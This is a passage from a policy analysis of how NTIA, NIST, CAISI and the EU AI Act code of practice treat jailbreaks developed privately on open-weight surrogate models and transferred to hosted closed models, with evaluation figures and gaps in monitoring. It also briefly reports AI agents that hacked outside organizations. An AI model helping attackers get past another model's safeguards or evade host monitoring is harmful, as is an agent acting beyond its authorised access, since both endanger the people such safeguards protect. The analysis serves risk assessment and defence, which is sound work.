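The benefits in the public-safety chapter partly mirror the risk of transfer, since defenders can also search open weights for flaws. NTIA adds that when outside auditors find a weakness in one developer's model, other developers may learn what to avoid in theirs. In the test case, a researcher who finds the jailbreak on A before the group does could warn B's developer.

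The two notes that cite Zou and colleagues directly both concern the benefits of open weights for research. In one, NTIA uses their paper as an example of safety research that open weights make possible. In the other, the paper helps support the point that research on open models can apply to foundation models in general. The same property makes jailbreaks transfer. If findings about an open model didn't apply to a closed one, the open model would be useless both to someone attacking the closed model and to a researcher trying to protect it.

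NTIA says that benefits must meet the same three conditions as risks. If small, already published models are good enough for attackers, they are probably good enough for many defenders too, so one more release adds little for either group. As with abuse images, NTIA does not apply its size threshold strictly here. One of its examples of a benefit for cyber defense is Security-BERT, a threat-detection model that NTIA acknowledges is too small to meet the definition.

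Defenders and attackers don't gain equally from a shared discovery, though. B's developer has to hear about the jailbreak and fix it, while an attacker only has to find it first. The report contains no estimate of which side gains more. Its summary leaves open whether the benefits of open weights for safety research outweigh the new misuse risks. Transfer is part of that question, although it isn't named there.

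### Would the proposed monitoring notice transfer?

NTIA wants the government to keep a list of possible risks, including unlikely ones. Each would have indicators to watch, thresholds that trigger a review, and a set of possible responses. Jailbreak transfer from open to closed models would fit this scheme well, but none of the indicators NTIA suggests would track it.

The most important suggested indicators for officials to measure are what the best closed models can do and how long open models take to catch up. NTIA calls this delay the "policymaking runway", since it gives the government time to prepare before a dangerous ability appears in an open model. The idea works for risks that come from the open model's own abilities, but in the test case the dangerous ability stays in B, and the group reaches it through a jailbreak without waiting for A to catch up. A long runway could even make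 transfer more attractive, because the hosted model can then do more than any open one.

The monitoring template at the end of the report has the same gap. Its one example is the risk that AI lets more people build a weapon. The template assesses this risk by how much expertise a person would still need and how hard the materials are to get, and a grid matches each combination to possible responses. For instance, if someone with a specialized master's degree could build the weapon using legally unrestricted materials, the government should consider restricting certain models or the materials.

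If officials applied this grid to the test case, they would test both open and closed models, so they might well discover that B gives dangerous help once jailbroken. The expertise indicator would then move, but it would move in the same way whether the jailbreak came from A, from a public template or from weeks of querying B. Publishing A would not change it. One of the possible responses is specific to closed models, but it covers fine-tuning through an API, not jailbreaks. NTIA offers the template only as an illustration, so officials could add an indicator for transfer, such as how often jailbreaks from newly released models work on leading hosted models.

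Some of the broader recommendations could apply to jailbreak transfer. NTIA wants criteria for testing certain models before their weights become public, with "the complete spectrum of model uses in mind". That phrase could include using an open model as a surrogate to develop attacks on closed ones, although the examples that follow are about deployment, distribution and business uses. NTIA also wants independent researchers to have access to some closed models, which would make transfer easier to measure.

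The recommendations lean towards action on B's side. NTIA asks officials to consider whether they can deal with a risk better at some point after the weights are released, and says that in many cases this is where the risk can be reduced most effectively. In the test case, that point is when the group's request reaches B. But the report doesn't apply this reasoning to jailbreaks, and it places no duty on either company.

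### What commenters told NTIA

None of the comments that NTIA quotes in its notes mention a jailbreak carrying over from an open model to a closed one, though some of the 332 submissions may have raised it in passages NTIA didn't quote. The quoted comments do bear on how to weigh the risk, and many discuss what baseline to measure it against.

Commenters generally supported a marginal-risk approach. Meta wanted NTIA to compare open models with existing technologies and with closed models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, also wanted a comparison with smaller models that carry similar risks and whose spread would be much harder to control. That argument applies directly to jailbreak transfer, since a limit on releasing large models would not restrict the small models used to develop the attacks. GitHub, which hosts software projects, argued that the available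 evidence did not justify government restrictions.

OpenAI's comment is the most useful one for the other side of the test case. It described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and said this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. OpenAI used the example to argue for the value of keeping weights closed, but it supports both sides when applied to transfer. The group's practice on A is invisible in the way OpenAI described, but the group must eventually use B, where the host has a chance to notice.

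Other commenters stressed the benefits. RAND, a research institute, wrote that when more people examine a model, someone is more likely to find problems its developer missed. IBM argued that evaluators need access to weights to do this properly. Anthony Barrett recommended that developers publish weights only after a period of controlled access has revealed no substantial harm. Such a period would give A's developer time to test whether jailbreaks transfer to closed models, but watching only for harm from A would not reveal whether they do.

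### What became of the report

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the report's mandate. Three days later he signed a new order requiring agencies to review what they had done under the old one.

The outgoing administration's last major AI rule also exempted published weights. The Commerce Department issued the rule in January 2025 to set export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

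In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which is much more supportive of open weights than NTIA had been. The plan leaves the decision to release a model to the developer and calls on the government to create a supportive environment for open models. NTIA's role is to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. The plan assigns the evaluation of frontier models for national-security risks to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute).

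## Guidance and testing by government AI safety institutes

The U.S. AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency within the Commerce Department. It wrote its draft guidelines on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, for developers, whereas NTIA wrote its report for the government. The guidelines are probably the closest thing to official US advice for a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

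The second draft, from January 2025, does not mention attacks that carry over from one model to another, either in its main text or in its long appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cites the 2023 suffix experiment by Zou and colleagues, but only to show that safeguards are brittle. Developers have to work out how to treat such attacks from the draft's general wording.

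### Is jailbreaking A a misuse of A?

The guidelines cover only dual-use foundation models, and the institute uses NTIA's definition of that term. Qwen3-8B is too small to qualify, so the guidelines wouldn't apply to someone releasing a similar surrogate. Suppose, though, that A is large and capable enough to qualify.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute defines misuse risk as the risk that "an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm". The group does seem to misuse A. In a footnote about access, the institute gives jailbreaking as an example of misusing access that someone obtained legitimately, which is a fair description of downloading A and breaking its safeguards. (A license that allows safety testing might complicate this, but the group isn't doing safety testing.)

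It is harder to say whether the group misuses A "to cause harm", because the harmful help comes from B. The definition doesn't require the misused model to supply the help itself. The institute also asks developers to write threat profiles, which set out who might misuse a model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, and how the model's capabilities matter to each task. A's releaser could write a profile in which the group finds a jailbreak on A, sends it to B and uses B's answers to hurt people. On that reading, the harm done with B's answers belongs in A's assessment because A made one of the tasks that led to it easier.

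But the institute then asks developers to forecast the model's dangerous capabilities, measure them and match safeguards to them, and a model that works well as a surrogate for attacking closed models may have no dangerous capabilities. The term "model flaws" in the guidelines' glossary better fits what the group exploits, because it includes weaknesses in safeguards. However, the institute mostly uses the term for problems that outsiders find and report, not for something a releaser should measure before publication. A releaser could therefore include jailbreak transfer in its assessment under a slightly broad reading of the guidelines, but no instruction requires it to.

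This difficulty does not arise for B, because the group deliberately misuses B to cause harm, and B's developer has to count that risk wherever the jailbreak came from.

### The passages that come closest

Several recommendations could apply to the test case. The institute never tells the two companies to account for jailbreak transfer, but the table shows what each recommendation would mean for them if they did.

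| Recommendation | For A's releaser | For B's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice 1.3: compare the model with tools attackers already have | Count other surrogates and public jailbreak templates | Count other sources of the same harmful help |
| Practice 1.3: update estimates when the wider ecosystem changes | Reassess A if a more dangerous hosted model appears | Reassess B if a good surrogate appears |
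| Practice 4.2: test safeguards with a realistic red team | Test whether people can misuse A itself | Let testers practice on open models |
| Practice 5.3: leave a margin of safety | Allow for new ways of misusing A | Allow for jailbreaks from future surrogates |
| Practice 7.3: share reports of misuse | Warn B's developer | Warn other hosts |

Practice 1.3 covers estimating the likelihood and severity of each kind of harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cites NTIA's report for its marginal-risk baseline but leaves out the three-condition test, so A's releaser would not have to show that A is riskier than smaller models. The releaser would still have to compare A with every surrogate already on the internet. Under the same practice, developers should consider whether a model could make malicious activity cheaper or more effective, and a better surrogate could do both.

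The baseline for the closed model, B, is different because it depends on where else an attacker could get the same help. If the open-weight model, A, can explain the same dangerous procedure once someone strips its safeguards, A's release lowers B's marginal risk. If A is useful only for finding jailbreaks that work on B, its release may raise the risk from B, since more people can get past B's safeguards. B's developer would have to know which kind of model A is to tell whether to raise or lower its own risk estimate.

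The recommendation about the wider ecosystem concerns changes that make the world more or less vulnerable to harm. That wording covers the release of a good surrogate, though the institute may have been thinking mainly of society's defenses. On that reading, the recommendation resembles the proposal by Jones and colleagues that hosts keep testing as other companies release new models. It is far less useful to A's releaser, which can revise its estimate after publication but can't recall the weights.

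The most practical advice for the test case is in Practice 4.2, where the institute wants a red team (testers who play the attacker) to match a real attacker's expertise, time and resources. Anyone attacking B can download open models and practice on them, so a red team that only sends prompts to B would be weaker than the attackers it is supposed to imitate.

Practice 4.2 also recommends that developers consider every level of access an attacker might have to the model under test, from an API to the model's own code and parameters. This does not cover access to other models. An attacker who has downloaded other models to use as surrogates still has only API access to a closed model under test, so a developer could follow the recommendation fully without considering surrogates.

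The institute also tells developers to consider what information about bypassing their safeguards might become public, whether they would learn of it before everyone else, and how quickly they could fix the problem. This advice would help B's developer if researchers published a jailbreak for A that also worked on B, but it wouldn't help much against the group in the test case, which publishes nothing.

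The margin of safety in Practice 5.3 is meant for surprises of that kind. It is a buffer between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk the model may turn out to pose, and it can allow for attackers who later learn new ways to misuse the model or circumvent its safeguards. B's developer could set the margin to allow for jailbreaks from surrogates that don't exist yet. The institute recommends a larger margin when the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain, but gives no method for choosing its size. A's releaser could leave a margin too, but the guidance on circumventing safeguards concerns A's safeguards and not B's.

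Practice 7.3 recommends sharing verified reports of misuse with other model developers, so it would do the most to connect the two companies. A's releaser could tell B's developer about a jailbreak, but only if someone discovered what the group was doing. The institute suggests that developers who publish weights keep a channel open for reports of misuse and consider offering the model through an API first. Its stated reason for the API period is to understand the model's own impacts, not to check whether its jailbreaks transfer.

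### "Proxy models" are not surrogates

The draft refers many times to "proxy models", the U.S. AI Safety Institute's term for models already in use whose capabilities may be similar to those of a planned model. A developer looks at how people have misused the proxy, and how well its safeguards have held up, to forecast what might happen with its own model. Proxy models are different from surrogates because this process doesn't involve attacking any model.

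An open-weight model A can be both a proxy for a closed model B and a surrogate for finding jailbreaks that work on B. If A is about as capable as B, B's developer might choose it as a proxy. The institute's advice to monitor how well a proxy's safeguards work would then lead the developer to collect jailbreaks that succeed on A, and trying them on B would be an obvious next step. But a developer choosing proxies by capability would probably overlook a small, weak model like Vicuna, which was a good surrogate for GPT-3.5.

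Proxy comparisons could also falsely reassure whoever releases A. Under the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, a developer can conclude that a model's risk is manageable if it scores well below a better-studied model on relevant questions. But a low score on those questions wouldn't make A less useful for developing jailbreaks.

### The first draft asked more of releasers

The practices in the July 2024 draft don't mention jailbreak transfer either, but some of their wording comes closer. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote that when attackers can run a model on their own machines, developers should consider other ways to watch for "patterns of malicious behavior enabled by the model". Jailbreaks developed on an open-weight model and used on a closed one would fit that phrase well. The second draft dropped this recommendation, though its cyber appendix still suggests following forums,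 news reports and security advisories for signs of misuse.

The first draft also told developers to assess what an attacker could achieve with a model's weights and by combining the model with other tools. The institute probably meant tools that make the model more capable, since the surrounding text is about getting the best performance out of a model during testing. But a developer releasing weights could have counted jailbreak-search software as one of those tools. In January 2025 the institute replaced this instruction with advice to maximize performance on the evaluation tasks, which has even less to do with surrogates.

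Other changes loosened the guidelines for all developers. The first draft, from July 2024, told developers to define how long red-team results should hold and to assume that attackers would have anything that became public in that period. The second draft asks them only to consider what may become public. Practice 5.3 in the first draft was "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed", and cancelling a deployment was one of the options. The second draft asks developers to consider whether to modify or delay a deployment if they can't manage the risk adequately. It also drops the glossary entry on jailbreaking, which had covered any method of making a model act against its designer's intentions.

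NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the notice that accompanied the second draft, gives general reasons but doesn't explain individual deletions. The institute wanted to stress marginal risk and to make the guidelines proportionate and useful for developers of open models. Together, the deletions leave A's releaser with less reason to think about transfer than under the first draft, while B's developer has nearly as much as before.

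### The same tactic in the cyber appendix

The cyber appendix, which covers models that help people break into computer systems, discusses how reliable such a model must be. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that an attacker can debug an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) many times against a local target, but using an exploit against a closely monitored remote target may require success on each attempt. The test case follows the same logic, with A as the local target and B as the remote one, but the institute applies it only to software.

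The appendix also recommends that hosts monitor accounts over longer periods for signs of cyber misuse. That could catch someone who spends weeks probing B, but it would work less well against a group that had practiced on A. The institute does warn that cyber attackers may have the skills to get around a model's protections, and it wants developers to test them against suitably skilled adversaries. In 2026, tests that simulate a serious attacker should include the use of surrogates.

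The appendix gives a simple formula for rare but severe events:

marginal risk = impact × increase in likelihood caused by the model

For A, the increase would be the group's chance of success with A minus its chance with the other surrogates and templates it could use instead. Nobody has good figures for either chance. Under the formula, even a small increase in likelihood could matter if the harm were very severe, so the existence of many other surrogates doesn't by itself show that the added risk from A is unimportant.

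For common attacks, the institute suggests scaling up the harm that already occurs. In its example, a model automates work that takes up 20 percent of an operation's time. Each attack then takes 80 percent of the original time, so an attacker can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many, and the added risk is a quarter of the baseline. The same calculation could apply to a surrogate that sped up jailbreaking, but only if it shortened the whole operation and not just the search for a jailbreak. The institute warns that real effects are unlikely to be so neatly proportional.

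### A draft that seems to have stayed one

NIST released the second draft of the guidelines on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. Days after the release, President Trump revoked an executive order that the institute had cited as one authority for them. The institute had also cited the National AI Initiative Act and a national security memorandum from October 2024, so the guidelines kept part of their legal basis. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's notice still presents the text as a draft, and there seems to be no final version, which would also have been voluntary.

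More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. The AI Alliance, a coalition that supports open AI development, sent a detailed response in September 2024 and says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a think tank, commented on the second draft. It drew on its own reports, including one on how the openness of models affects malicious use.

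### NIST's taxonomy does name the route

In March 2025 NIST published a new edition of AI 100-2, which classifies and defines attacks on machine-learning systems. AI 100-2 treats transferring attacks between models as a standard technique. According to the document, some jailbreaking suffixes work on several models, so using open-weight models to attack closed systems that people can reach only through an API is feasible.

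That statement is more direct than anything in AI 800-1, which the same agency released about two months earlier. But AI 100-2 is meant to give people a common vocabulary, so naming an attack there doesn't make it part of any company's risk assessment. Its point about suffixes is also dated, but it still holds for newer kinds of attack. A developer that read both documents would learn from AI 100-2 that B's attackers may use A, and could then apply AI 800-1's advice about realistic red teams, though AI 800-1 doesn't tell it to do so.

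### What CAISI tests in open models

CAISI has evaluated several open-weight models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Of these evaluations, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has the most detail on safeguards. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so it tested the same kind of copy that the group in the test case would have.

To test for cyber misuse, CAISI wrote 30 plainly malicious requests and tried 30 public jailbreaks, then reported the most effective jailbreak for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits but had no openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

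These tests measure how vulnerable the open model itself is to misuse. CAISI cautions that the results are a lower bound, because people who run an open model themselves can remove its refusals. The tests don't show whether a jailbreak that someone develops on GLM-5.2 will also work on Claude or GPT.

CAISI already has most of what it would need to find out whether attacks developed on open models carry over to closed ones. It tests models for hijacking, which it describes as hiding malicious instructions in emails, websites or other data that an AI agent reads. It used 31 public attacks and an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. No public attack hijacked GLM-5.2, an open model, and it withstood more rounds of the automated search than other open models, though fewer than the US closed models. CAISI could save the attacks that its system finds on an open model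 and run them on the closed ones. It could do the same for jailbreaks, which unlike hijacking attacks come from the user. To learn whether the open model helped, CAISI would need to compare these attacks with an equal number developed without it.

In the September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models responded to 94 percent of malicious requests when a jailbreak was used, compared with 8 percent for US models, and their agents were 12 times more likely to be hijacked, according to GovConExec, a publication about government contracting. NIST's announcement of the results quoted the commerce secretary on the danger of relying on foreign AI. That concern is about the use of DeepSeek's models and doesn't cover attackers who develop jailbreaks on them to use against other companies' models.

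A compliance rate is a poor substitute for testing transfer directly. DeepSeek's models might be bad surrogates despite the 94 percent figure, because if nearly every jailbreak works on an open model, success there is little help in predicting which ones will work on a closed model. A model that resists more, such as GLM-5.2, could give an attacker a better test, in which case ranking open models by how often they refuse would reverse their order of usefulness for transfer. Vicuna is evidence against this, since it was easy to break and suffixes developed on it still worked on several hosted models in 2023.

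CAISI's published evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, covers capabilities, censorship and popularity but doesn't include a jailbreak test. A month after release, the model had been downloaded from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same age and less than 5 percent as often as gpt-oss. Popularity helps in estimating how many people a model's own flaws could affect, but it is much less useful for judging the risk of jailbreaks carrying over to closed models, because an attacker needs only one copy of the open model.

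### Joint tests with the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly assessed Moonshot's next major model in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which again covers the open model's own capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

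The gap was wider in exploit development. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. The two institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the US closed models to measure their full ability, so these figures show roughly what a complete jailbreak could unlock.

Capability tests bear on transfer because an attacker who could get equally good help from an open model would have little reason to jailbreak a hosted one. The results for Kimi K3 suggest that a skilled cyber attacker still had a good reason to do so in July 2026. They show how valuable a hosted model's help would be to an attacker, but not whether practicing jailbreaks on an open model would help the attacker get it.

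The timing also allowed a transfer test. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of cyber tests, so a full search for transferable jailbreaks may not have been practical. But a finding about transfer could change the release only if it came before the weights were published, and it would also give hosts a few days' warning.

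The UK institute has also attacked the classifiers that safeguard hosted models, using only queries and no help from an open-weight model. Such tests could show a host that its safeguards have holes, while tests of open-weight models could show a releaser that its model is easy to misuse. Neither kind of test shows whether the open-weight model makes the holes in the host's safeguards easier to find.

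The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does make that connection, but it is a survey and contains no original experiments. A future edition could replace its cautious "may" with figures for particular kinds of attack, and the institutes' tests on current models would be a good source.

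## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Unlike NIST's guidelines, the AI Act binds companies that offer very capable models in the EU. Only the Safety and Security chapter of its code of practice could apply to the test case, and it never mentions jailbreaks that carry over from one model to another. Its general wording still gives B's developer several reasons to prepare for them. A's releaser has far fewer reasons, and probably none if A is small.

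### Which models have systemic-risk duties

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. A model with about a billion parameters and a large training dataset will usually exceed this threshold. Most surrogates in published experiments are therefore probably general-purpose models.

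The safety duties start at a threshold a hundred times higher. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate models as subject to these duties, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

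Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. Providers that use a free and open-source license can skip some documentation, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that they must still notify the Commission of systemic risk and take steps to make the model safe.

A small surrogate falls well short of 10^25. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

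A developer would have to train an 8-billion-parameter model, the size of Qwen3-8B, on about 200 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) to reach the threshold. That is several times what developers of such models have reported. The Commission also counts computing used to generate synthetic training data, so total computing can be somewhat higher than these token counts imply. If A is that small and has an open-source license, its releaser must publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, but these rules don't require it to assess how people might misuse A.

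Some large models could also escape the duties. A provider can contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark results, although the duties continue while the Commission decides. That evidence concerns the model's capabilities, so the provider of a model that had fallen behind the leaders might succeed even if the model were still an excellent surrogate. The independent experts who chaired the drafting ask the Commission to narrow the rules further by enforcing the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the official *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, and they warn that hundreds of models may pass 10^25 within a few years.

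Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. An attacker who trains an open model on a closed model's answers to make it a better surrogate would normally use a tiny fraction of that, and so wouldn't become a provider.

### Who signed the code, and how enforcement stands

Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page. The signatories include Mistral AI, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere, all of which have published weights for some of their models. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to this report.

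Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have not signed the code. Meta said the code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Many of the surrogates in the experiments were Meta's Llama models or Alibaba's Qwen models. Where the Act applies to their models, companies that haven't signed must explain how they comply without the code, and the Future of Life Institute notes that they should expect more scrutiny. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

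The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their safety duties. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of use, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which quotes her from the Euronews story. Both incidents involved agents, and no outside group jailbroke a model, so the outcome may reveal little about how the AI Office would treat the test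 case.

It also has few people to look into such questions. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The drafting chairs had asked for 100 in the AI safety unit.

### Taking model A through the chapter

Suppose model A is large enough to have systemic-risk duties and its releaser has signed the code. The code's Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, most of them divided into numbered measures. Before putting A on the market, the releaser must identify systemic risks, analyze them, decide whether they are acceptable and mitigate any that aren't.

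Identification starts with a list of risks that could stem from the model. The releaser considers the nature and sources of each one and decides which are systemic. It must always include four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The harm in the test case would probably involve weapons or cyberattacks, which are already on the list of risks. The releaser therefore has to decide only whether transfer is one of the ways A could contribute to those risks, and doesn't have to recognize transfer as a new kind of risk.

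The releaser faces that decision when it writes scenarios for how each risk might occur. It chooses how many to write and in how much detail, as long as the choice is appropriate. It could include a scenario in which a group practices on A and then attacks B, but no measure specifically requires one.

If the releaser includes that scenario, it must gather general information about the risk. The suggested methods include a literature review, which would quickly turn up the experiments on transfer. The releaser must also evaluate A, which it could do partly by trying A's jailbreaks on hosted models. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. This estimate can be qualitative, such as "unlikely" with a high impact. A more precise one would be hard to justify, since nobody has measured how much one more surrogate adds to the risk.

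It is harder to decide whether the risk from transfer is acceptable. The chapter allows criteria other than tiers for some risks, but for the four listed risks the releaser must define tiers based on what a model can do. It may add other measures, such as risk estimates. A good surrogate could easily be in the lowest tier, so a releaser that took transfer seriously would have to add it to tiers designed for a different problem.

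If the releaser found the risk unacceptable, it would have to withhold or restrict A until it had reduced the risk. Most of the suggested mitigations, such as refusal training and filters, protect A itself, but two could help B:

- The releaser could offer access in stages and hold back the weights at first, which would leave time to test A's jailbreaks on hosted models.
- It could offer other companies tools for reducing the risks from A. A collection of jailbreaks that work on A would be useful to a host that wanted to test its filters.

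The releaser also has to send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why A's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.5, on what goes into the report, fits jailbreak transfer better than any of the earlier steps. The releaser must describe how the model's release materially changes the "systemic risk landscape" in ways relevant to assessing and mitigating risk. This wording isn't limited to risks that stem from A, so a surrogate that made many hosts' filters less effective would plausibly qualify. Most of its examples are technical advances such as new model designs, although one concerns the effectiveness of mitigations. But Measure 7.5 only requires the releaser to inform the AI Office, which would then have to decide whether to warn anyone.

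### When harm has already happened

The rules on serious incidents apply more clearly to A. Signatories must report an incident if their model's involvement led to the harm "directly or indirectly", and the report must describe the chain of events. In the test case, A is part of that chain because the group used it to develop the jailbreak.

A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. These periods start only when the signatory learns that its model was involved, and whoever released A might never find out.

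B's developer is much more likely to file a report, which must analyze the root cause, including the inputs that people used and how they got around the safeguards. The analysis could reveal the jailbreak, though probably not where the group developed it. If B's developer traced the jailbreak to A, it would have to tell the AI Office when describing the chain of events, but it wouldn't have to tell A's releaser.

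An incident can also change later risk assessments, because signatories must take relevant information about serious incidents into account throughout a model's life. Once A's releaser knew that a case like this had happened, ignoring transfer would be much harder to defend.

### Does the harm stem from A?

Before any incident, it is less clear whether the releaser of an open-weight model has to account for jailbreaks that transfer to closed models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the code, on who inside a company manages systemic risk. It does so using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. These methods give different answers when applied to transfer.

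The ordinary meaning gives some support to counting it. The Safety and Security chapter has a non-exhaustive list of possible sources of systemic risk, which can give rise to that risk alone or in combination with other factors. The list includes "release and distribution strategies", which covers a decision to publish weights, and "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems". The glossary defines the use of a model as use by anyone, so the group's private practice is a use of A.

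The entry on interactions is weaker support than it looks, because A and B never exchange anything in the test case. The group takes text from one and sends it to the other. A related list includes models that collude or conflict with each other, so the drafters were probably thinking of AI systems that interact directly. The entry on release strategies is a better argument, because publishing A's weights let the group practice on A privately.

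Most of the surrounding text supports the opposite reading. The commitments on assessing and mitigating risk concern systemic risks "stemming from the model". An appendix also makes specificity to high-impact capabilities an essential characteristic of a systemic risk. In A, the group doesn't rely on any such capability. The experiments on surrogate size suggest that a much smaller model might have worked just as well, so it is hard to call the risk from A specific to frontier models.

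A supporter of the broader reading could reply that the appendix doesn't say whose capabilities matter. The harm in the test case depends on high-impact capabilities, though they are B's. The chapter also treats weapons and cyberattack risks as systemic from the outset, so the releaser wouldn't have to establish that again for each route to the harm. The word "stemming" is still a problem for this reading, because most people would probably say that the harm stemmed from B, which provided all the dangerous help, when A was used only for practice.

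The chapter's purpose offers some support to both sides. Signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and to take precautions where the science is incomplete. Transfer is a demonstrated way around safeguards, so ignoring it would serve that aim badly. But B's developer already has to deal with the same harm, and the aim alone doesn't show that A's releaser must do so too.

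A releaser that left transfer out of its assessment would therefore probably comply with the chapter, though the AI Office could reasonably argue otherwise. The omission is easier to defend because many surrogate models are already available. The chapter has no general marginal-risk test like NTIA's, but its descriptions of the weapons and cyberattack risks include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, and the releaser could argue that one more surrogate lowers those barriers only slightly.

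### Whose guardrails?

The list of sources also includes "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", but this entry does not cover the test case. It is listed among the properties and circumstances of the model under assessment, so for A's releaser it means the vulnerability of A's own safeguards. A model with weak guardrails is risky because of what that model will do once someone removes them, which is the separate problem of stripped open models.

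In the test case, the harm results from a failure of B's guardrails. Strengthening A's guardrails might not help, and could even make A a better surrogate. The entry does apply to B, wherever the group developed its jailbreak.

### What B's developer must do

The harm clearly stems from B, which provides the dangerous help after its safeguards fail. Measure 5.1 requires B's developer to make its safety mitigations "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking as an example. It makes no exception for jailbreaks developed on another model. No hosted model resists every attack, so a successful jailbreak wouldn't by itself prove a violation. The developer has to keep the overall risk acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people getting around its mitigations.

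It is less clear that the developer has to test B with jailbreaks from open models. Appendix 3.2 requires the developer's testers to be at least as good as relevant attackers at drawing out what the model can do. Like NIST's advice on realistic red teams, this arguably calls for surrogates. But the appendix is mainly about measuring B's capabilities, which the developer can do more easily by giving testers a version of B with few or no safeguards. Testing that version shows what a perfect jailbreak would unlock.

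Appendix 3.3 is more useful because it covers tests of the safeguards. The developer must test B's safeguards more thoroughly the more its safety case depends on them. The developer must also use at least state-of-the-art techniques, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice, and consider how people have already got around the safeguards. Testing B only with suffixes from 2023 would not meet this requirement, since newer attacks transfer much better.

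I think a good evaluation of a leading hosted model should include a test with open surrogates, though the chapter doesn't say so. The developer could object that it has B's weights and can search for jailbreaks directly on B, using internal numbers that an outside attacker lacks. If B's safeguards withstood a thorough search of this kind, they would probably withstand most transferred jailbreaks too. But a search with full access may well succeed, and the developer would then know that B had a weakness but not how easily an outsider could find it. A test with open surrogates would help the developer find out, and it would take few resources compared with the other evaluations in the chapter.

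Appendix 3.3 also tells the developer to consider how likely its mitigations are to become more or less effective. Future open releases might make them less effective, and the developer can allow for this in its safety margin.

### Could a new open release trigger a new assessment of B?

Under Measure 7.6, B's developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for B's safety has become materially weaker. The listed examples include developments that suggest the risk assessment is "materially inaccurate". Evidence that jailbreaks from A regularly got past B's safeguards would probably meet that standard. A's release alone wouldn't, because otherwise every host would have to update its report whenever someone published a model.

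The developer would then have to repeat the whole process of identifying, analyzing and mitigating risks, within a reasonable time. It would have to give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it.

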